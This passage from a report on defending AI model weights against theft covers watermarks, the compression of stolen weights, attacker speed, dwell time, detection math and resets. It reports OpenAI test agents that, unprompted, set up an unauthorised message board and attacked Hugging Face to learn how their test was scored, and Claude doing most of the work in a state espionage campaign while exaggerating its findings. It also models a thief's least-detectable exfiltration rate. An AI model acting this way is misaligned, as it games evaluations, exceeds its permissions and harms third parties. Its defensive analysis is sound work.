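Trade-secret law avoids this difficulty by listing copying, downloading and uploading alongside stealing. Prosecutors must show that the accused meant to benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. They do not have to show that the owner lost the use of anything. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts under this law and seven of economic espionage, which also requires a link to a foreign state. In August the judge let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction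 for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Google still had its documents, and this mattered again at sentencing. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and asked for three months of home confinement (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). They also cited the judge's finding that he had never used the documents to build a product. A museum can give a court a valuation of missing jewels, but Google had lost only the assurance that nobody else had its designs, which is hard to price when the person who took them has not yet used them. The judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

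Governments can also act against whoever might profit from a copy. In October 2026, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can make it harder for a company to raise money or buy equipment, but they don't remove the files from its computers. A government also has to name its target, so the owner must first find out who has the copy.

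### Marks that identify a stolen copy

A forensic watermark is a hidden signature inside the weights, which the thief copies along with them. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested a 128-bit watermark, which is enough to record a time and a particular data centre or server. If a company marks each server's weights differently, it can trace a leaked copy to the server it came from.

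The mark consists of very small changes to many weights. If σ is the standard deviation of the weights in a layer, and R is the number of weights chosen to carry the mark, each chosen weight changes by

γ = 6σ / √R

Suppose an owner hides a single bit in a million weights by moving each one up or down by 0.006σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights. An owner who knows which weights to read and which direction each one moved can add up the changes to get 6,000σ. Random variation in a million weights adds up to only about 1,000σ, so the mark is easy to detect. A thief who does not know the pattern sees nothing obvious to remove.

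A thief may train the model further, which changes the weights. To help the mark survive this, Brown and colleagues encoded the 128 bits with an error-correcting code, which can rebuild a message from a damaged version, and placed the mark in a direction that further training was unlikely to disturb. Marking one layer took a tenth of a second. After they trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words), fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the message without error.

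The watermark test did not include deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Its training was also light compared with what the paper's own research suggests a thief would do. The same paper describes compressing a small model to a fraction of its size and then repairing it with training on a billion tokens, over 800 times as many as in the watermark test. A mark made of tiny changes might not survive that compression and retraining, even if the thief did not know it was there.

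Reading the mark also requires access to the stolen weights. An owner can examine a copy that someone posts online, but not one that a foreign laboratory keeps on its own servers. The French company Mistral could examine its leaked model because the copy appeared on a public website in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy was watermarked, but he did not say whether the watermark had identified the source. The model stayed public. A company can use a watermark to learn which server to repair or whom to sue, and to support a case for sanctions, but not to recover the copy.

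### How much an incomplete copy is worth

This makes it more important to stop a theft before it is complete. Unlike half a necklace, which still has half the gems, half of a model's weights may not run at all, because each layer works on the output of the one before. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, and their calculation counts an attack as a failure if the owner detects it before all the weights have left. On that assumption, an alarm halfway through a long transfer is still useful, even though the thief keeps everything copied so far.

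*Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the attackers at Fireworks reached some customers' datasets, secrets and incomplete model weights. How serious a partial theft of weights is depends on which part the attackers got. Many companies train a small addition to a model that anyone can download, and that addition may be the only secret part even if it is a tiny share of the total data.

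A defender could try to make stolen fragments less useful by changing the weights during the theft. In part of a language model, two tables of numbers affect the result only through their product, much as 6 × 4 and 3 × 8 both give 24. The server can keep changing both tables without changing what the model does, so that pieces copied on different days no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief who has both tables from the same day can get around this by calculating their product, which never changes, and working back from it to a standard version of the tables. They made one recovered layer work inside a smaller model after only tens of training steps. Recovering a whole model at once was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down and require them to use more computing power.

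An incomplete copy of a model can still be useful to a thief. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that some open models could lose up to half their layers and, after a little retraining, still answer test questions almost as well. A thief can also send a rough version of every layer instead of an exact version of a few. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way. The original scored 56.5% on a multiple-choice exam. After retraining, a version about 7% of the original size scored 54.9%, and one less than 4% of the original size scored 48.4%. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6%, so nearly all of the ability came from the compressed copy.

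Their results for a larger model, which they retrained much less, were worse. Compressed to about 9% of its original size, it scored 48.5%, down from 70.5%. Both models are tiny compared with the ones that companies most want to protect, and one exam is a narrow test of what a model can do. Still, a thief who compresses the weights first could have a complete and fairly good copy by the time the owner stops the transfer at 10% of the original size.

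## Attacks prepared in advance and run at machine speed

An owner can stop a theft partway only if the attack lasts long enough after the first alarm for somebody to act. A burglar has to cut each safe where it stands, but an attacker who targets software can do most of the work beforehand on other computers, and the part on the victim's network may last seconds.

### Work done before the first alarm

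Engineers have long wanted to rate a software barrier by its "work factor", the effort needed to get through it compared with the attacker's resources. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the example of a four-letter password, for which there are 26^4 = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker typing one guess a second at a terminal needs more than five days to try them all, while one who can test a million guesses a second needs less than half a second. A rating in minutes would therefore depend on the attacker's equipment as much as on the barrier.

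It is easier to estimate how long a password will take to guess, because anyone can count the possible guesses. To attack most software, an attacker looks for a mistake in it, and Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that anybody could reliably estimate how long that search would take. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* recounts that "tiger teams" had already found flaws in one software system after another in the early 1970s.

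An attacker who finds a flaw does not have to repeat the search for each victim. A burglar who can cut one model of safe in 30 minutes needs another 30 minutes for the next safe, and the alarm can ring each time. Suppose instead that an attacker buys a popular firewall, spends 90 days finding a flaw in it and rehearsing, and can then get through any identical firewall in a tenth of a second. No victim has a sensor on the attacker's practice machine, so none of them can detect those 90 days of work. Spread over 200 victims, the work comes to less than 11 hours each, and each victim's firewall delays the attacker by only a tenth of a second.

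Sandia's *Red Team Metrics* (2008), a set of slides on measuring simulated attacks, divides an attack into discovery, development and execution. The defender's sensors can detect execution and any probing of the network during discovery, but not development on a private computer.

Several attackers can also use the same flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before a patch existed in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. Physical barriers have a similar weakness, since a thief with a stolen combination can open a vault in seconds, even if it would resist a torch for hours. But a combination normally opens only one vault and the owner can change it, whereas a software flaw affects every copy until each owner installs the patch.

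Preparation is also getting faster. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test that required it only to exploit known ones. McQueen and colleagues had allowed 5.8 days for each attempt to find or write an exploit. If a model needs only hours, an intruder who meets an unfamiliar barrier halfway through a network can work on an exploit during the attack. Those hours would give the defender time to respond only if a sensor had already detected the intruder.

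### Breakout, hand-off and time to exploit

Two security companies publish the best-known figures on attackers' speed. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells software that detects intruders on its customers' machines, released its figures for 2025 with its annual threat report. Kutscher (2026) summarised the figures from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates breaches for clients, in *M-Trends 2026*. They come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025.

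| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Figure for 2025 | Earlier figure | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | First access to a network | Move to a second system | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | About 48 minutes in 2024 | Criminal intrusions |
| Hand-off time (Kutscher) | First access to a network | A second group receives access | Median of 22 seconds | Over 8 hours in 2022 | Intrusions passed between groups |
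| Time to exploit (Help Net Security) | Release of a patch | First use of the flaw in an attack | About −7 days on average | 63 days in 2018 | Flaws that attackers used |

The 48-minute breakout time for 2024 is derived from CrowdStrike's report of a 65% increase in speed. Comparisons over longer periods are less reliable. CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* put the average at nine hours in 2019, but at just under 19 minutes for Russian state attackers. With groups this different, a change in the mix of cases can shift the average by hours even if no attacker gets faster.

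A defender who plans for the average could also lose to most attackers, because a few slow breakouts can raise the average. For example, breakouts of 5, 5, 10, 20 and 105 minutes average 29 minutes, but four of the five are faster than that. Breakout time is also measured only for intruders who reach a second system, so the figure leaves out those the defender stopped on the first machine and those who found everything they wanted there.

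The fall in hand-off time is larger but easier to misread. In a hand-off, one group breaks in, perhaps through a malicious advertisement, and passes its access to another, such as a ransomware gang. The first group used to sell access on underground forums. Now its malware often installs the second group's tools during the original infection, so the 22 seconds mostly measure how long one program takes to install another. The second group may not start working by hand until much later. In one case that Help Net Security describes, it did so about 70 minutes after the infection. Hand-offs of any kind appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022.

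The change still matters to defenders, who once had most of a working day to clean up a minor infection before a more dangerous attacker took an interest in it. Kutscher advises them to treat routine malware alerts as warnings of a second intrusion.

Time to exploit measures when attackers start using a flaw relative to the release of its patch, not how fast they move inside a network. A figure of −7 days means that, on average, attackers began using a flaw a week before the vendor released a patch. Many attackers had therefore finished preparing before defenders could install a patch, and even an owner who installed every patch on the day it came out would have been too late for many of those flaws. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, and most flaws are never used, so it does not mean that an attacker has a way through every barrier.

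CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell protection against fast attackers, and each sees only its own cases. Mandiant's clients have usually suffered something bad enough to need an investigator. Neither company's figures include attempts that failed quietly or that nobody has noticed. The averages are therefore poor estimates for intrusions in general. This matters less for the fastest case, because a single breakout in 27 seconds shows that a defender who needs a minute to notice an intruder can be too late.

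### The 1-10-60 rule

In the late 2010s CrowdStrike used breakout time to set a target for defenders, the "1-10-60 rule". The company said the best organisations detect an intrusion within one minute, understand it within ten and eject the intruder within an hour. The rule in effect puts numbers on Schwartau's detection and reaction times, with breakout as the deadline.

The rule was fast enough for the average attack at the time. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* compared it with the previous year's average breakout time of 1 hour and 58 minutes. Descriptions of the rule differ on whether the hour includes the first two steps. If it does, a defender who meets the rule finishes 58 minutes before the average attacker breaks out. If it doesn't, the three steps take 71 minutes in total, which leaves 47 minutes.

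Few organisations came close. MSSP Alert's *Organizations Need to Address “Breakout Time” CrowdStrike Report Says* reports that organisations in a 2019 CrowdStrike survey took an average of 162 hours to detect, investigate and contain an incident, including 31 hours for containment.

By 2025, a team that used its full hour would have finished 31 minutes after the average criminal breakout. In the fastest case, the intruder reached a second machine within the minute allowed for detection. Scaling the rule down to match the new average would leave about 15 minutes in total. If detection took one minute and a human analyst still took ten, four would remain to remove the intruder. Meeting a much shorter target would mean letting software act before anyone has looked at the alert.

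CrowdStrike's announcement of its 2026 report does not mention the rule. In the announcement, Adam Meyers, who runs the company's operations against attackers, says security teams must be faster than the adversary, but he sets no time limit.

A defender who misses the deadline has not necessarily lost anything valuable. Breakout makes an intruder harder to remove because there are more machines to check, but the intruder may still be far from the data. In the vault example, breakout is like getting past the fence. The rule was a sensible way to stop small intrusions from growing, but a poor measure of whether a thief would get away with a particular file.

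### Intrusions run by AI

AI can take over the work that human attackers do inside a network. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Anthropic's model, Claude, and passed the work off as legitimate security testing. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

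Claude sent several requests a second at its busiest, but each stage of an intrusion still took hours. In one example, finding and exploiting a weakness took one to four hours of Claude's work and two to 10 minutes of a person's. In another, taking data from a database and sorting it took two to six hours, with five to 20 minutes of human review. A defender who noticed either stage as it began and responded within an hour would have had a good chance of interrupting it.

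The campaign's main advantage was the number of intrusions it could run at once. If the shorter operator times in Anthropic's examples match the shorter Claude times, and the longer match the longer, an operator spent one minute for every 18 to 30 minutes of Claude's work. With perfect scheduling, one person could therefore have supervised about 18 to 30 intrusions in parallel. For a defender who protects one company, this makes attacks more frequent but no faster, and physical protection depends on attempts being rare.

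People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, including the use of stolen credentials and the choice of data to take. They had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported credentials that did not work. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, so its account contains little about how quickly the victims noticed.

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone directing them to. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test that included many impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an independent evaluator, found that one agent had set up the main message board without permission. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about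 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the main model involved was an internal research prototype never intended for release.

The attack developed over days, but parts of it were very fast. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials. Early the next morning, the same agent found a weakness in the platform. After a second agent reproduced it, hundreds of others abandoned their projects to join in. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the work took hours and would have taken a skilled person weeks.

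Sharing gave the agents some of the benefits of preparation. Each newcomer could start from what the others had learned, without repeating their failures. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances in the test, because the results would help the others.

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, roughly two days after they first ran commands on its servers. A much slower attacker could also have done a lot in two days. The timings are approximate because Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct many of them and relied on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

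Tests on simulated networks show more clearly how far a model can get without help. On one network used by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called The Last Ones, a model must complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, gives the institute's latest published results on this network. The two best models completed the attack in six and seven out of ten attempts, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in one out of ten. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had reported the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks.

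These results measure steps and the amount of text a model processes, not time, so they are evidence of independence rather than speed. In a separate exercise, according to Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a task that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours, which makes the model about 70 times faster. The task involved analysing a program, which an attacker could do before the intrusion began.

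Even an unreliable model can be useful to an attacker who can afford many attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for two of Anthropic's models and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

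But AISI's networks have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The models also start with access to the network. On a defended network, every extra attempt is another chance to be detected. If each has a 20% chance of raising an alarm, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of raising at least one. An attacker who tries many things at once gives up some stealth, and newer models do not seem to be much better at evading detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 evaluation by the security company Irregular, gave Astra 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol.

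### What speed does not shorten

When an attack takes seconds and a response takes an hour, the attacker can often steal a password or an encryption key before anyone responds, but a very large file takes longer to transfer. The figures for breakout and hand-off measure how quickly attackers spread through a network, not how quickly they take data out of it. In CrowdStrike's fastest example of theft, data began to leave within four minutes of the first access, but CrowdStrike does not say when the transfer finished.

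DeepSeek's 865-gigabyte V4-Pro would take almost two hours to copy at one gigabit per second, no matter how quickly the thief reached it. A defender who noticed the transfer as it began and took 71 minutes to stop it, as the looser reading of the 1-10-60 rule allows, would cut it off about 44 minutes before it finished. On a connection a hundred times faster, the same defender would be too late.

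Some barriers do not depend on connection speed. A company can encrypt a stored copy of its weights and keep the key on a device with no network connection. A thief may copy the encrypted file in minutes, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10^19 years, and a computer a million times faster would still need about 10^13 years. The work factor, which failed for most software, is useful here, provided that the encryption has no flaw and the thief cannot get the key some other way. Encryption of the stored copy does not protect a server that is running the model, because the server needs the weights in usable form.

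A company can also require a second person to approve any bulk copy of the weights. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms with two keys, held by different people, so that one deception or breach of trust would not be enough. An attacker who has taken over one administrator's account must then wait for someone else to approve the copy, and an unexpected request may alert that person. This works only if the first administrator cannot switch off the requirement.

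The second person can still make a mistake, and attackers are good at causing them. Help Net Security reports that voice phishing, in which an attacker talks a victim into giving access, started 11% of the intrusions whose origin Mandiant could identify in 2025. Some attackers phoned help desks pretending to be employees who needed a password reset. A model that works 70 times faster than a person could help an attacker prepare a more convincing request, although it does not make the approver think any faster.

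Disconnecting a network forces the attacker to get a person or a device across the gap, so doors and guards matter again, as does the physical race between intruder and response. The difficulty is making sure the network really is disconnected. OpenAI meant its agents to be isolated from one another, but they all used the same internal store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it.

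Kutscher recommends separating backups from a company's main system of user accounts and storing them in a form that nobody can alter. Unalterable storage helps against ransomware gangs, which try to destroy backups, but it doesn't stop a thief from reading them, so only the separation helps keep weights secret. Separation cannot cover every copy, because a model that answers customers over the internet has to run on machines they can reach, at least indirectly. Astra's attacks on fully hardened targets failed in Irregular's tests, but an attacker who can't get through such defenses quickly may still be able to stay nearby and wait for somebody to open a way in.

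## Detection when the intruder can wait

A burglar who works slowly gives the guards more time to arrive. On a computer network, though, working slowly can help the intruder, because a defender is less likely to notice a small transfer every night than a single enormous one. A patient intruder tries to avoid triggering an alarm, whereas intruders who break out within minutes are trying to act before the defender can respond.

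### Stealth first, then speed

Physical security analysts have long allowed for careful intruders. Rodriguez (2007), in *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model*, a lesson from the Sandia course, teaches that an intruder can follow any route by force, deceit or stealth. Sandia Labs' *MINDPT*, a report from the 1970s, describes a program that finds good routes for a saboteur who changes tactics partway. The saboteur keeps the chance of detection as low as possible until the guards could no longer arrive in time, then takes the fastest way to the target. In the vault example, a thief using this plan would climb the fence and open the door as quietly as possible. At the vault, the thief could be as loud as necessary, because the remaining work would take only 170 seconds and the guards need 180 to arrive.

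A thief who hid between the fence and the door for a month would have to eat, sleep and avoid every patrol, but a program can sit idle on a server for months using almost no resources. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor, a program that gives intruders hidden access, and links it to suspected Chinese spies. The intruders installed one copy after the victim had begun investigating them, and a timer stopped that copy from contacting its operators until a date months in the future.

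The same intruders could also work fast. A log reproduced by Yoder and colleagues shows that the intruders began copying a domain controller, a server that stores an organisation's accounts and passwords, at 03:37. They had the copy in less than five minutes and deleted it 28 minutes after starting. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM stayed undetected for 393 days on average, so a defender could have more than a year to find them but only about half an hour to catch them before they deleted the copy.

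### How long intruders stay

Dwell time is the time an intruder spends inside a network before detection. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and so start with legitimate access.

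The 14-day median overstates how well defenders detect intrusions. Victims' own staff were the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52% of cases. Outsiders told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers told the victim 44% of the time, because a victim who doesn't know about the attack won't pay. Many of the dwell times were therefore short because the attacker chose to reveal the intrusion. Someone who steals model weights to use them has no reason to reveal the theft, so the espionage figure is a better guide to that kind of theft.

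Even 122 days may be too low, because the figures leave out the most successful spies, who are never found. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports that the BRICKSTORM attacks affected dozens of organisations and went back at least three years.

BRICKSTORM lasted so long partly because the intruders put it on network appliances, such as the devices that connect remote staff. Many of these appliances cannot run the detection software that companies usually install on laptops and servers. Kutscher adds that intruders can use an appliance's own functions to read passwords passing through it, without touching a laptop or server. They can then log in as employees. In several cases that Yoder and colleagues investigated, the intruders used valid credentials to open a company's internal code store and download whole projects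 as ZIP files, much as a programmer might.

### What a 90-day log leaves out

Many companies delete logs after 90 days. If an intruder enters on day 0 and such a company finds out on day 393, its logs go back only to day 303, so they no longer cover the break-in or the ten months that followed.

This happened in many of the BRICKSTORM investigations, and Yoder and colleagues often could not establish how the intruders had got in. Without knowing this, a company can't be sure it has closed the route they used. The surviving evidence pointed to appliances at the edge of the network, and in at least one case the intruders had used a flaw that was unknown at the time.

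A company without logs also can't tell what the intruder took, since copying leaves every file in place. Mandiant warns that such a company may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so. An AI company in that position would not know whether a rival had its model.

Keeping logs for longer would help, although 13 months would still be too short for some cases, since an average of 393 days implies that some intrusions lasted longer. Intruders also erase logs from the machines they control, so Mandiant recommends sending every entry to a central store immediately and raising an alarm when a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. Old backups can help too. Some of the BRICKSTORM intruders had removed their backdoor before anyone looked for it, and investigators found it only in backups of the machines.

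### The best speed for a patient thief

A thief who copies data slowly is less noticeable on any given day but has to stay for more days. The example below uses invented numbers to show how a thief could balance these two risks.

Suppose the thief wants S gigabytes and copies r gigabytes a day, which takes S/r days. Each day brings a hazard, roughly the chance that the defender detects the thief that day after failing to do so earlier:

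daily hazard = a + b·r²

Here a is the risk of simply being on the network, and b·r² is the risk from moving data. Multiplying by the number of days gives the total hazard:

H = (S/r) × (a + b·r²) = S(a/r + b·r)

The chance of finishing undetected is e^(−H). Copying faster reduces a/r, and copying more slowly reduces b·r. The total is lowest when its derivative, S(b − a/r²), is zero, which gives

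r = √(a/b) and H = 2S√(ab)

If S is 1,000 gigabytes, a little more than the 865 gigabytes of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and a = 0.001 and b = 0.000001, the thief's best rate is about 32 gigabytes a day. At that rate, the theft takes about 32 days and the thief has a 94% chance of escaping detection.

| Rate (GB a day) | Days needed | Chance of escaping detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% |
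| 32 | 32 | 94% |
| 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |

The thief doesn't need to know a and b precisely, because any rate from 10 to 100 gigabytes a day works nearly as well as the best one. Copying everything in one day is a bad plan, and so is spreading the copying over almost three years.

If a = 0, the thief runs no risk by just being there, and H becomes S·b·r. The thief can make that as small as desired by slowing down. At one gigabyte a day, the chance of escape is 99.9%. Unlimited patience therefore defeats any defence that detects only the movement of data, unless the model becomes worthless before the thief finishes. (A cap on outbound data would limit r even if nobody noticed the thief.)

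The advantage of moderate speed depends on the squared rate in the formula. If the risk from moving data rose only in proportion to the rate, the total for the whole theft would be b·r × S/r = b·S at any speed, and the thief would do best to copy as fast as possible. A steeper rise is plausible when small transfers are hidden by the daily variation in normal traffic and large ones stand out, but its exact shape would depend on the network.

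Brown and colleagues use a simpler model, in which a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily chance of detection. They set p at 0.1%, the value used here for a. They acknowledge that their model leaves out any increase in detection when the thief is more active, so a thief in their model should always use all the available bandwidth.

Dwell times provide a rough check on a, the daily risk of detection while sitting still. If that risk were constant, a median dwell time of 122 days would imply a value of about 0.0057. With that value, the thief's best rate rises to about 75 gigabytes a day, and the chance of escape falls only to 86%. The true value of a is probably lower, because the spies in Mandiant's figures were also doing other things that could expose them, and the figures exclude spies who were never found. Estimating b is harder because it depends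 on how much a company's normal traffic varies and how closely anyone watches it.

To stop such a thief by detection alone, a defender would have to make idle intruders much easier to detect. The total hazard grows only with the square root of a, so making idle intruders four times easier to detect doubles it, and the chance of escape falls from 94% to 88%. To lower that chance to 50%, the defender would have to raise a to 0.12, 120 times its original value. An intruder who did nothing would then last about eight days on average. The thief can also reduce S by compressing the weights. At the original value of a, compressing them to a tenth of their size cuts the total hazard tenfold and raises the chance of escape from 94% to more than 99%.

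### Sensors that fail together

The formula for P_I works only if sensors fail independently, but sensors on one computer network often depend on the same administrator accounts. An intruder who steals one of those accounts may be able to blind many sensors at once, so adding sensors may raise the daily hazard less than the formula predicts.

The BRICKSTORM intruders did something close to this. Many companies run their servers as virtual machines, simulated computers that share physical hardware, and manage them all from one program. With an administrator account for that program, the intruders copied whole servers, including domain controllers and password vaults. Yoder and colleagues point out that the originals probably had security software installed, but the intruders read the files without switching the copies on, so the software on them never ran. An intruder with one such account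 could get around the security software on every server the program managed.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a formula for two intrusion detectors, A and B, that miss shares Q_A and Q_B of attacks:

chance that both miss = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks. Engineers had already met this problem when they gave safety systems two separately written programs and hoped that the programs would fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that claims of independence are rarely correct, and that in some experiments the covariance was far larger than the product.

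Suppose that in 5% of attacks on a company, the intruder uses a stolen administrator account to switch off every detector. Each detector also misses about 5.3% of the other attacks, which brings its overall miss rate to 10%. Multiplying the overall rates gives a combined miss rate of 1% for two detectors, but together they actually miss 5.3% of attacks. With three detectors, the product is 0.1% and the true figure is 5.0%. Adding more detectors can't bring the miss rate below 5%, because the intruder would switch those off too.

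A worse detector would help more if it had a different weakness. Suppose the company replaces its second detector with a monitor on separate hardware that the administrator can't control. The monitor misses 30% of attacks overall, but only 20% of those that use a stolen administrator account. Together the two detectors miss about 2.5% of attacks, less than half as many as before. They would miss 3% if their failures were independent, but the monitor does best on the attacks that the first detector is most likely to miss. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise testing detectors separately against each type of attack, since an average miss rate hides the differences that matter when a company chooses a pair.

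Yoder and colleagues suggest a check of this kind. An appliance's management address should contact the internet only to fetch updates and send crash reports to the manufacturer. Any other outbound connection from that address is very suspicious, and a separate firewall can record it even if the intruder controls the appliance.

### Resets that need no alarm

A defender can also remove intruders without knowing whether there are any. Changing every password on a schedule locks out anyone who has stolen one, and rebuilding a server from a clean copy removes most hidden programs.

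van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, turned the question of how often to do this into a game. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Each has a button. Pressing it takes control of the resource but costs something, and neither player can see the other press. A player finds out who was in control only by pressing. Each player's score is the share of time spent in control, minus the average cost of the presses.

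A defender can make attacks unprofitable by resetting the server often enough. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker as much as 30 days of control are worth. If the defender resets the server every 25 days, even an attacker who breaks in immediately after a reset gets only 25 days of control, so a rational attacker gives up. If the attacker can't time the break-ins, resetting slightly more often than every 60 days is enough, because the average break-in comes halfway between resets and yields less than 30 days of control.

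If the defender can't reset that often, a fixed schedule is dangerous, because an attacker who learns when the last reset took place can break in just after each one and keep control almost all the time. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply this to the common rule that employees must change their passwords every 90 days. A thief can discover a change by trying the old password, but the owner can't tell whether anyone has stolen the new one. They recommend random intervals, because if a reset is equally likely on any day, the attacker gains nothing by knowing when the last one happened.

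The defender's score depends heavily on the resources each side spends per move. Against an attacker who learns the time of the last reset, a defender using random intervals scores about 0.13 when both sides spend the same on each move, and 0.75 when the attacker spends four times as much. Bowers and colleagues therefore favour virtual machines, which a company can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes, whereas rebuilding a physical server means wiping it and reinstalling everything.

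Van Dijk and colleagues offer FlipIt as a model of attackers who want lasting control, rather than those with a single mission. A defender who controls a server 95% of the time has done well in the game, but the attacker still controls it for about 18 days a year. At 100 gigabytes a day, the attacker can copy 1,000 gigabytes of model weights in ten of those days, and resetting the server afterwards doesn't make the copy useless.

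Resets can still keep a thief from waiting. In the earlier illustration, the best plan took 32 days and gave a 94% chance of escape. If the owner rebuilds every server weekly and the thief has to finish between two rebuilds, the thief must copy 143 gigabytes a day, and the chance of escape falls to 86%. With daily rebuilds, it falls to 37%. The thief could instead keep to 32 gigabytes a day and break in again after each weekly rebuild, since the part already copied is safe on the thief's own computers. If each of the four extra break-ins carries a 5% risk of detection, the chance of escape is about 76%, so the thief does better to finish within a week.

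These figures assume that a rebuild removes the intruder completely. Restarting a machine would not have removed BRICKSTORM, because the intruders changed the startup files to run it again. They also typically kept access to two or more other appliances as backups. A company that rebuilt its servers every day but never rebuilt its network appliances would leave such intruders a way back in.

### Secrets in pieces that expire

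Some secrets, such as model weights, can't be replaced every week like a password, because that would mean training a new model each time. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) presents a method for such long-lived secrets. It splits the secret into pieces and keeps replacing the pieces without changing the secret.

In the simplest version, any two pieces are enough to recover the secret. Suppose the secret is 7. The owner picks a random straight line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 3x, and gives three servers its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points fix the line and reveal the 7. A single point reveals nothing, because a line through it can have any value at zero. (Real systems use arithmetic with remainders, which makes this strictly true.)

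To renew the pieces, the servers add a random line that is zero at x = 0, such as 5x. The pieces become 15, 23 and 31, and the secret is still 7. A thief who stole 10 from the first server last week and 23 from the second this week would draw a line through both and get −3 instead of 7. Each server contributes part of the random line, so none of them knows the whole change. Each must erase its old piece afterwards.

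The thief now has to collect enough pieces within one period. For a secret that must last five years, weekly renewal cuts the time available from five years to one week, as Herzberg and colleagues point out. Suppose any three of five servers can recover the secret, and a thief has a 1% chance of breaking into each server in any given week. Without renewal, the thief almost certainly has three pieces within five years. With weekly renewal, the chance of getting three in the same week at any point in those five years is about 0.26%.

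That calculation treats the break-ins as independent, so it has the same weakness as multiplying the miss rates of sensors. One administrator account that opens all five servers would give the thief every piece in a day. The original method also relies on a common clock and on messages that arrive immediately, but a real attacker may be able to slow the network. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a later version that works without these assumptions.

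The method is most useful for protecting the key to an encrypted copy of the model weights. Each piece is as large as the secret, which hardly matters for a key but would multiply the storage needed for the weights. Periodically transforming the weights on a running server applies a similar idea, but Brown and colleagues defeated that defence in tests.

### Decoy files

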